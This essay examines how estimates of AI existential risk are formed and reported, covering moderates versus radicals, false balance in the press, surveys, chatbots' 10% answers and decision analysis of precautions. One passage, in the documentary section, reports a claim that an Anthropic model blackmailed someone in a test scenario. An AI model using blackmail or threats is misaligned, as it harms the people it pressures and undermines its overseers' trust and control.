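In 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that moderates' work makes them reason more carefully. He used "moderates" for people who try to get AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures, and "radicals" for people who campaign for drastic changes such as a pause. He spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff who know a lot about AI and notice when he is bluffing. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who can't check the details and whose attention is hard to get. He thought this made many radicals careless, but said it wasn't a strong reason to think moderates had the better strategy.

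Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for believing "nice-sounding moderate things". He gave two examples connected with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The "bio anchors" report used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate when AI would transform the world, and its median was about 2050. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI by 2070 at about 5%. Yudkowsky thought these figures sounded reasonable to the people who gave them because the figures fitted in socially, and that people who follow the evidence instead get called extremists. He allowed that others become extremists because they enjoy it, and named Yampolskiy. Another commenter asked Yudkowsky what proof he had that Yampolskiy wasn't just saying what he believed.

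Several people answered that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim Shlegeris hadn't made, since Shlegeris had defended moderate strategies, not moderate credences. Shlegeris plainly doesn't find the situation reassuring, since he describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". He also said that his argument didn't apply much to 2020, when people weren't yet pressing companies for specific safety practices. Another reply was that Shlegeris's post claimed that moderates have certain advantages, not that they are always right. A few mistaken moderates don't refute that, just as a few mistaken radicals wouldn't refute the claim that radicals think more clearly.

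A defender of Yudkowsky thought this missed his point that the two reports contained bad reasoning, not just unlucky guesses. He compared them to a published proof whose error nobody notices until someone finds a counterexample, after which mathematicians should ask why they missed it. Critics replied that mistakes always look more obvious afterward, and that people should get credit for correct predictions but not for saying later that the answer had been obvious.

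Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late for a median, judging by how quickly AI has advanced since. But the bio anchors report gave about a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and one reader took Yudkowsky's own remarks from 2021 to imply about 50% by then. The difference is real but not enormous. Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, so a wish to seem moderate did not keep him at 5%. And two examples chosen by a critic can't show that moderates as a group reason worse. Showing that would require collecting the forecasts that both groups made before the outcomes were known and scoring them all.

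Tetlock's experiments support part of each side's case. Shlegeris answers to people he respects and who know the subject, which should make him more careful. But he also knows roughly what they think, and people shift their opinions toward those of an audience whose views they know. One commenter similarly argued that moderates get feedback from reality "as interpreted by people at AI companies" and may absorb those people's assumptions. Shlegeris agreed that moderates can become too friendly to the companies. Radicals who have publicly committed to a position may put their effort into defending it, as Tetlock found with participants who stated their opinions first.

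### Private and public estimates

If social pressure changes what AI researchers say about risk, their private estimates should differ from their public ones. The direct evidence of such a gap is mostly anecdotal. In the same discussion, Shlegeris said that he makes his more provocative remarks privately, sometimes in fairly large groups, and agreed that people who deal with AI companies can't always speak freely about them. But that concerns criticism of companies, and someone could soften such criticism while giving an honest p(doom). Hinton's two figures aren't evidence of a gap either, because he stated both in public and explained the difference.

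Surveys don't show whether researchers give different estimates in public than in private. Grace and colleagues published researchers' answers without names, but there is no matching set of public statements by the same people. Comparing the survey's 5% median with the 10–25% that some company heads have given would mostly compare different people. A survey could test for social pressure by telling a random half of the researchers that their estimates would appear beside their names. Lower estimates from the named half would suggest pressure to sound calm, and estimates bunched around 10% would suggest pressure to sound moderate.

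If researchers gave the same estimates publicly and anonymously, that wouldn't prove they were free of social influence. The National Academies note that accountability can change either what analysts say they think or how they think. Someone who has worked for years among people who put the risk at 10% may sincerely believe that figure, and would also give it anonymously.

### A motive is not a refutation

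Even if Carlsmith had chosen 5% because it would sound sensible to his colleagues, and nothing suggests that he did, anyone could still check the argument in his report. He multiplied six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened: 65% that it becomes feasible to build AI systems able to plan and seek power, 80% that there are strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe ones are much harder to build, 65% that some seek power in damaging ways, 40% that this leaves humanity permanently disempowered, and 95% that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5.1%.

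In the exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky singled out the 80% for ridicule. Raising it to 100% would increase the total only to 6.4%. A critic who thinks the risk is above 50% has to dispute several of the other numbers or argue that disaster could happen without some of the steps, which Carlsmith accepts is possible. Those objections would be just as strong if he had faced no social pressure when he wrote the report.

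A person's motive for giving an estimate matters more when they offer no argument for it, because listeners then have only that person's judgment to go on. If listeners learn that a panelist says 10% to every audience because it never causes trouble, they should stop treating her 10% as evidence. But her motive isn't evidence that the risk is higher or lower than 10%.

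## False balance, and how a divided field is presented to the public

Most people learn what AI experts think from journalists, who decide whom to quote and how much space each person gets. False balance means presenting two sides of a question as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one of them. A reader who trusts a falsely balanced report may settle on a middle position that hardly any expert holds.

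### How newspapers balanced climate change

The best-known case is American coverage of climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and read 636 of them, roughly every sixth one. In 340 of these, they could classify how the story treated the claim that people contribute to global warming:

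| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Only the case for it | 6% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on the case for it | 35% |
| Roughly equal attention to both views | 53% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on doubts | 6% |

In 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasised the human contribution to global warming. Balanced coverage became the norm in 1990, as a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople gained attention, even though the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was growing more confident that people were warming the planet.

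Quoting both sides is a professional rule, and Boykoff and Boykoff don't accuse reporters who follow it of political bias. The rule also saves a reporter from having to judge a claim that she lacks the time or training to check. But it is easy to exploit. In a plan leaked in 1998, industry opponents of climate action proposed to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations. They would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If reporters always place the truth between two camps, anyone with the money to create a camp can change where reporters place it.

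The Boykoffs also found that 78% of 367 stories gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (Inkstain, 2008) accepts that newspapers had a false balance problem but objects that this part of the study confuses scientific findings with what people ought to do. This is a good objection, because two people can agree about the causes of warming and disagree about a carbon tax, so a balanced story about the tax need not misrepresent the science. Similarly, a report can fairly give equal space to supporters and opponents of a pause in AI development, whatever experts think the risk is.

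Coverage of climate science has changed since 2002. Boykoff's follow-up, *Flogging a dead norm?* (2007), found that American newspapers still diverged from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004 but did so less in 2005 and 2006, while British papers showed no major divergence. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles, 90% represented the science accurately and 150, or about 6%, were falsely balanced. The rate of false balance was 7% in the *New York Times* and 4% in the *Washington Post*, both of which were also in the first study.

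The two studies used somewhat different categories, and the later one included letters and opinion pieces, so the earlier figure of 53% and the later 6% are only roughly comparable. Canada's *National Post*, Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and Britain's *Daily Mail* did much worse than average, with only 71–73% of their articles accurate. Even so, McAllister and colleagues think people should stop citing the 2004 study as a description of current coverage.

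In *Beyond false balance*, Brüggemann and Engesser (2017) studied climate coverage in five countries and found that reporters quoted people who rejected the consensus, but usually in a context that dismissed their views.

### One expert on each side

Readers could correct for false balance if a report also told them how many experts were on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether they do. He first showed participants how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and asked them to estimate the film's overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some also read one excerpt from the film's most positive review and one from its most negative, labelled as such.

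In three versions of the experiment, people who read the excerpts gave the well-reviewed films average scores 1.6, 2.5 and 4.9 points lower, even though everyone had the full count and the excerpts should hardly have mattered. Their scores for the mediocre films fell by less, so they distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided critics. The effect was largest in the version that made participants rate each excerpt before scoring the film.

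Koehler then used real answers from a panel of leading economists. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements and the panel's verdict on it:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
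| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

About half the participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. For the first two statements, the comments made people think the economists agreed less, and made them less willing to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. For the last two, the comments made little difference.

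Koehler suggests several explanations. Readers may forget that someone picked the dissenting comment because it dissented. They may also sort the experts into two camps and move toward weighting the camps equally. Or the conflict may leave them unsure. His experiments don't show which of these is right.

Stating the consensus in words may work better than a table of numbers. *When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered participants' estimates of scientific agreement, even when they also read a consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. The drop disappeared when participants then read a statement about where most experts and evidence stood, and some estimates rose.

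Changing the number of guests on each side seems less useful. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people mock television debates about vaccination against an invented disease. A debate with five supporters of vaccination and one opponent protected viewers no better than a debate with three on each side. Explaining false balance to viewers beforehand did reduce the damage, at least among the highly educated people who took part.

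### What a fair report on AI risk would look like

About 97% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, which gave reporters a clear standard for judging their stories. AI researchers have no such agreement about extinction. When the 2023 survey asked about the risk without setting a deadline or narrowly defining the cause, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. This is more like economists' split over the minimum wage than their near-unanimity about a carbon tax. A news story that quotes disagreeing experts on AI risk therefore accurately shows that the field is divided.

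Even when a field is divided, a two-sided debate can mislead people about how its researchers disagree. No more than about one in twenty surveyed researchers put the risk from AI above 70%, and many said 2%, 10% or 20%. If a television debate had one guest who put the risk near zero and another who put it above 95%, it would leave out the researchers in between, and viewers could easily conclude that the field consists of two equal camps at the extremes. *A Farewell to Balance* (AICGS) similarly argues that climate coverage gives too much space to denial and too little to debate among people who want to tackle the problem.

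Inviting two guests could be reasonable if experts cluster in two groups, as Field's research suggests. An editor would then want a typical member of each group, but the most extreme member usually makes a livelier programme.

Expert opinion is lopsided on some narrower claims. Few researchers think disaster is nearly certain, so a report that presented this as the view of half the field would be falsely balanced. The survey contradicts the claim that no serious researcher worries about extinction, so giving that claim equal weight would also be false balance. An editor has to decide which claim the guests are debating before judging whether the debate is balanced.

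Expert opinion is also a weaker guide to the evidence on AI risk than on climate change. Climate scientists' agreement rests on measurements that others can check, while many of the AI researchers surveyed had hardly thought about extinction before they answered.

### Accusations from both sides

People who doubt the danger of AI and people who fear it can both find reasons to complain about the press. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that criticism of the idea of existential risk from AI sometimes gets extensive media coverage, although hardly any scholarly papers develop it rigorously. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI.

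They respond to the shortage of sceptical papers by carefully setting out and assessing three of the sceptics' arguments, and they don't accuse journalists of false balance. The shortage alone wouldn't show that newspapers give a poorly supported view equal time. Someone who thinks a risk is imaginary has little reason to spend a year writing about it, so the sceptics' arguments might be better than their publication record suggests.

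In 2026 a documentary drew the opposite accusation: *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks what kind of world AI will create for his child. He interviews people who fear extinction, including Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Kokotajlo, and critics of AI's present harms, such as the linguist Emily Bender. He also interviews enthusiasts, such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

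In her Techdirt article *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the film makes weak claims look respectable by putting Yudkowsky, whom she describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction, next to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The film starts with the most frightening predictions and doesn't tell viewers that Yudkowsky has said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

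Weiss-Blatt also objects to the film presenting Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, as the middle ground between those who expect doom and those who want to speed AI up. The film ends with his call to action. She says his centre received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included coordinating the message of people worried about existential risk, and that the film's producers chose AI as their subject after watching Harris's *The AI Dilemma*. If she is right, viewers who adopt his position as a compromise are adopting the view of one side's ally.

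The film's defenders can point to its range of interviewees, which reviewers praised along with its access to the industry's leaders. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged in a comment under her article that the film includes the optimists' claims. One critical reviewer complained that Roher let both enthusiasts and pessimists exaggerate without challenge, which suggests the film wasn't rigged for one camp. And since the film openly follows one man's fears, it may not need to include a representative sample of experts.

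Weiss-Blatt defines false balance as treating views as equally valid when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one of them, but she doesn't show that the evidence on extinction overwhelmingly favours the sceptics. Comparing credentials doesn't show this either, because Hinton and Bengio are eminent computer scientists who put the risk at 10% or more. She has a better case against featuring Yudkowsky's near certainty prominently without saying how few researchers share it.

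Some of her strongest objections are about accuracy rather than balance. An interviewee in the film says that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail someone "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers had worked through hundreds of prompts and designed the scenario to produce that behaviour. If so, the film misled viewers on that point, and interviewing another optimist wouldn't have corrected the error.

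Opening with the most pessimistic guests may have had some effect too. In Koehler's experiment with economists, people were more willing to base policy on the panel's opinion when the first comment they read came from someone who agreed with the statement. But the order didn't change how much agreement they perceived among the economists, and the effect of a two-sentence comment is weak evidence for the effect of half an hour of film.

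### What most AI news is about

Most news about AI has been very different from the documentary. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviews the research. A 2018 study of British news found that nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found similarly optimistic coverage with few critical voices. In a review of 30 studies, most found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic story.

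Most of these studies predate the surge of interest in chatbots. Nielsen notes that, according to early research, British headlines about the newer systems swung between great promise and imminent danger. The older results are still evidence against the idea that the press has generally been obsessed with killer robots. They don't show that it has played down the risk of extinction, because a positive story about a new product may not mention that risk.

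Relying on industry sources also doesn't guarantee reassuring news. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A reporter who talks mostly to companies could therefore write both excited stories about their products and alarming stories about where those products might lead. This reporting is most likely to leave out people who doubt both the excitement and the alarm, such as Bender, who accused the industry of shouting about a monster to distract people from its own practices.

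Some editors have simply reported the disagreement. In a 2023 Q&A with CJR, a magazine about journalism, John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said his publication's article on the statement just reported it and mentioned the differing views of AI's dangers. That avoids taking sides, but readers also need to know roughly how many experts hold each view, and surveys are the obvious source for that.

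### Turning a survey into a headline

When AI Impacts published its 2023 survey, many headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This made the median answer sound like a shared opinion, although nearly half of respondents gave 10% or more. The headlines also usually left out that the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Other researchers objected to the survey itself. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. He notes that for some questions, respondents had to assume that AI will one day outperform humans at every task. But the question behind the headlines didn't require that assumption.

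Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who answered the survey and later regretted it, complains that it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. The criticism is fair, but the version of the question that named a loss of control got a higher median answer, so a more specific question might have produced more alarming headlines.

In the same article, Katja Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and would rather fund research that does. Scientific American's headline overstates the article, which reports reasons to suspect bias but doesn't show that the survey exaggerated anything.

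### Why chatbots agree on 10%

People can now skip the news and ask a chatbot. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 survey's broadly worded question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and averaged its answers:

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
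|---|---|---|
| Number answering | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0–70% | 3.5–15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

Averaging each model's five answers smooths out some of its variation, which makes the models look slightly more alike than they are. A rough correction using Kauk's figures for how consistently the models answered raises their standard deviation to about 5.8 points, still a quarter of the researchers'. Newer models also agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for models released before 5 March 2026.

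The language models' near-unanimous answer of about 10% is weaker evidence than it would be from 241 well-informed people who had studied AI separately, because the models learn from overlapping collections of text. Those collections probably include this survey question and articles about its results. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped further by the training developers use to make models behave acceptably.

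An average of this kind hides disagreement. Suppose 241 pupils each read the same list of their teachers' heights and reported the typical height. Their answers would be almost identical, even if one teacher was very short and another very tall. Similarly, the narrow range of the models' answers may show only that the models summarise human opinion in similar ways. It doesn't show that people agree, and it adds little evidence about the risk.

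Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain if models are simply repeating estimates from their training text. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to about 13% at the highest. Asking models to reason for longer barely changed their best guess but raised the upper end of their plausible range. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models are starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but his data can't distinguish this from differences in what developers trained them on. A better test would be to train a model on text without any published estimates of AI risk and then ask it the same question.

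Someone who asks three chatbots and gets 9%, 10% and 12% could easily believe that three independent sources have confirmed a moderate estimate. If she averages their answers with the survey results, she may count the same researchers twice. She would learn more by asking a chatbot how widely the researchers' answers varied and checking its reply against the survey.

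## Hedging what you do rather than what you believe

Someone who knows how widely researchers disagree may still have to make a decision, such as whether to vote for an AI safety law. She could move her estimate of the risk toward the middle, or she could keep her estimate and hedge her action by choosing an option that does tolerably well whichever view is right.

People often treat good reasons for hedging as reasons for a middling estimate of the risk. "We can't rule out a disaster, so we should take precautions" may be sensible advice, but it doesn't imply that the chance of a disaster is moderate. Most people who insure their homes against fire think a fire is very unlikely. They pay because the premium is small and the loss would ruin them, and they don't need to believe the risk is 30% to justify doing so.

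### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. If the probability of disaster without it is p, the precaution prevents an expected loss of p × 0.1 × 1,000, or 100p. It is worth taking when 100p is more than 1, or p is above 1%. In general, the threshold probability is the precaution's cost divided by the product of the share of risk it removes and the size of the loss.

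| Credence in disaster | Expected loss prevented | Gain after paying 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 40 | 39 |

A person who puts the chance of disaster at 2% and a person who puts it at 40% should both vote for the precaution, even though their estimates differ by a factor of twenty. Someone who puts it at 0.4%, close to the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022, should vote against it.

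If these three voters averaged their estimates, each would arrive at about 14% and vote in favour. Two of them would have done so anyway, but the third would be voting for something that her own reading of the evidence suggests is not worth doing. The need to make a decision doesn't give her a reason to defer to the others, though she may have other good reasons to do so.

Averaging their estimates also hides their next disagreement. If someone proposes an equally effective precaution that costs 10 units, the threshold rises to 10%. The person at 2% should now refuse and the person at 40% should accept, but at a shared 14% both would accept.

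The threshold depends just as much on how well the precaution works. If the original precaution removed half the risk, the threshold would be 0.2% and even the sceptic should support it. If it removed only a hundredth, the threshold would be 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If they are right, no estimate of the risk, however high, would justify restrictions as a way to reduce it.

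A large enough loss can also justify guarding against a very unlikely risk. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could put the loss at a billion units, which would lower the threshold to 1 in 100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any cost. A reader of their essay replied that guarding against small risks is sometimes clearly right, since nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power plant to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking.

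Growiec and Prettner find that, even without an infinite loss, a planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the extinction risk can't be reduced to zero. That can change if well-being at any one time has no upper limit, because the possible abundance may then outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk.

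### Half-measures

A middle belief need not support a middle policy. Suppose the original precaution works only at full strength, so that half of it costs half a unit and removes no risk:

| Credence in disaster | Do nothing | Half-measure | Full precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 2% | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.5 | 39 |

People who want the full precaution and people who want none should all think the half-measure is worse than doing nothing, even though it looks like a fair compromise between them.

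Other safeguards provide most of their benefit at partial strength. If half strength removed 9% of the risk and full strength 10%, the person at 2% should stop halfway. Her first half-unit would prevent an expected loss of 1.8 units, and the second only 0.2. The person at 40% should still choose full strength, because the second half-unit would prevent an expected loss of 4. Whether a moderate policy makes sense therefore depends on how much each increase in strength adds to the safeguard's benefit, as well as on the risk.

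Restrictions on who can get dangerous AI capabilities may be closer to the first kind. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Mild restrictions therefore delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most. To stop the spread, they argue, governments would have to license new models and restrict open-weight ones, which would do great harm to freedom and research. They would rather work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by strengthening the cyber-defences of hospitals and power grids.

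But a few months can be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A short delay could prevent a lot of harm, but only if hospitals use it to fix their software.

Yudkowsky has proposed a question that would bring out such differences. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he would ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. One commenter objected that there may be no such minimum, because every policy leaves some probability of extinction. Still, the answers would show who expects half-measures to help, and p(doom) figures don't show that.

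### Keeping options open

An intermediate step can be the best choice when it lets people learn something before they commit themselves. Suppose releasing a new AI system would gain 50 units if it is safe and lose 1,000 if it is dangerous. A government could allow the release, forbid it for good, or spend 5 units on a test that always gives the right answer. If the chance of danger is 10%, these are the expected results:

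- Release now: 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55
- Never release: 0
- Test first, then release only if safe: 0.9 × 50 − 5 = 40

With these figures, testing is the best option for anyone who puts the chance of danger between 0.5% and 90%. Someone who puts it at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% can therefore both support testing, without first agreeing on the midpoint of 31%.

That wide range depends on the test being perfect. If the test misses half of all dangerous systems, testing is the best choice only for people who put the risk between 1% and about 8%. Someone who puts it at 40% should then want to forbid the release, because a pass would not reassure her enough. Whether testing first is a good compromise therefore depends on the quality of the test, however moderate the proposal may sound.

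The results also have to arrive in time. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), AI Futures Project recalls that in early 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a COVID pandemic as speculative because nobody had yet proved that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it. By the time they had proof, it was too late for the easiest precautions. AI Futures Project accepts that other scares came to nothing, and asks only that people act on their best guess.

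Reversible steps are attractive for a similar reason. A government can end a delay, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Restrictions can be hard to remove too, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on AI would permanently expand government power. The encryption case they describe is mixed evidence for this. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions. Restrictions on AI would be easier to reverse if they expired unless legislators renewed them.

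### Agreeing on what to do

People with opposed forecasts have already agreed on some precautions. In July 2025, Kapoor and an AI 2027 author attended a two-day workshop meant to find strong disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised when it didn't. In November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* set out what Kapoor, Narayanan and three AI 2027 authors all believed.

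Their forecasts were still far apart. The three AI 2027 authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. Yet all five wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate models, governments to build technical expertise and whistleblowers to have better protection. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

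None of them had to adopt a forecast halfway between 2033 and the 2070s. In a 2025 guide to their views, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they care more about common ground on policy than about agreement in belief.

People can also support some safeguards for reasons unrelated to extinction. The research organisation RAND argues that if AI incidents become common, companies or countries that manage them well could overtake rivals that adopted AI earlier. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.01% could support resilience for that reason alone.

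Agreement ends when a precaution has serious downsides. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies and 25% opponents, and thinks people making the hard trade-offs should keep in mind that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced. Agreement also doesn't guarantee action. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan said they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers.

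### Can policy do without the probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep estimates of extinction risk out of policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, a reliable model or a good forecasting record. Astronomers can justify their estimates of asteroid risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but forecasters have no comparable basis for estimating extinction risk from AI.

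That leaves the forecaster's record, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the natural argument for trusting it, which is that when some superforecasters say 17%, the events happen about 17% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another also knows the true probabilities but never goes below 1%, so she would report 1% for a one-in-a-million risk. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show that the first is better. So someone with a good record on ordinary questions could still be greatly overestimating tiny risks.

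They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a risk estimate nobody can explain doesn't provide one. They conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

Critics answer that any decision implies some weighting of the possibilities. One reader pointed out that preparing for one future often means doing worse in another, so whoever sets the priorities has judged how likely each one is. In the first example, a government that turns down the 1-unit precaution is acting as if the risk were below 1%, unless it doubts that the precaution works. Aryeh Englander, another reader, said that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. He also thought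 that policies should have to do more good than harm if the risk is high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, asks how much restrictions would increase the risk and what range of estimates the recommended policies suit.

The critics are right that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the judgement. At zero risk, the 1-unit precaution loses 1 unit, so Narayanan and Kapoor's rule would exclude it, even though people who put the risk at 2% and at 40% should both want it. They could defend the rule by saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable argument against banning open-weight models, but it is much weaker against spending public money on safety research, which restricts hardly anyone.

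Their doubts about precision matter less when every plausible estimate is on the same side of the threshold. A legislator with an imprecise credence of 2% to 40% can support the 1-unit precaution without narrowing the range. She is stuck only on the 10-unit precaution, because its threshold falls inside that range. The calculation also requires her to know her options and roughly what they would do. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that policymakers deciding how to use AI in public services often lack this knowledge, and the same is surely true of many decisions about extinction risk.

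### A position that isn't a midpoint

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Kapoor and colleagues claim that even if AI keeps improving quickly, the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how soon it transforms society. Their two-axis view rests on this claim, though it can also look like a compromise because they reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the wish to preserve existing institutions as they are.

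Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. Sceptics reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds promising drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the delay, but ask how regulators could make testing faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulations. This is a proposal to work on a particular obstacle, not a position halfway between curing everything and changing nothing. It would be a poor proposal if trials weren't what held medicine back.

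AI Futures Project challenges the claim about slow institutions, arguing that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement, and expects AI companies to automate their own research without waiting for anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against reading too much into the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Both sets of figures are old by AI standards, and newer data on how organisations use AI could favour either side.

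Kapoor and colleagues are also testing whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve. If reviewers start accepting the papers, that will weaken one reason to doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, even if hospitals are still as slow to adopt AI.

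Slow institutions don't make every danger smaller. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that the resilience they favour requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI system may take just as long to fix weaknesses that criminals could use AI to exploit.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their view with the one in AI 2027 could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, which suggests they did not choose their position as a safe compromise. But they say people can consistently accept their economic arguments without their safety arguments. The journalist Derek Thompson does roughly that. He agrees that AI will change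 the labour market slowly, but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action.

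## How to tell whether a middling estimate follows the evidence

Suppose a colleague puts the chance of an AI disaster by 2100 at 15%. You can't tell from the number alone whether she worked it out from evidence about AI or chose it because nobody would object. Five questions can help, and they work just as well for estimates of 0.01% or 99%.

| Question | Sign of trouble | What the answer can't show |
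|---|---|---|
| Does her estimate change when only the range of opinions changes? | She moves to 30% after hearing a stranger say 99% without giving a reason | Whether she should defer to people who know more |
| Does it survive a change of response scale? | She says 15%, but later "1 in 5,000" | Which answer is closer to the truth |
| Can she name evidence that would move it? | Nothing would, or it could only go up | Whether she judges the strength of that evidence correctly |
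| Does her private figure match her public one? | She says 15% on stage and 50% over dinner | Whether her friends have influenced the private figure |
| Does it imply short-term predictions that someone can score? | Anything that happens in the next five years would fit | Whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to extinction |

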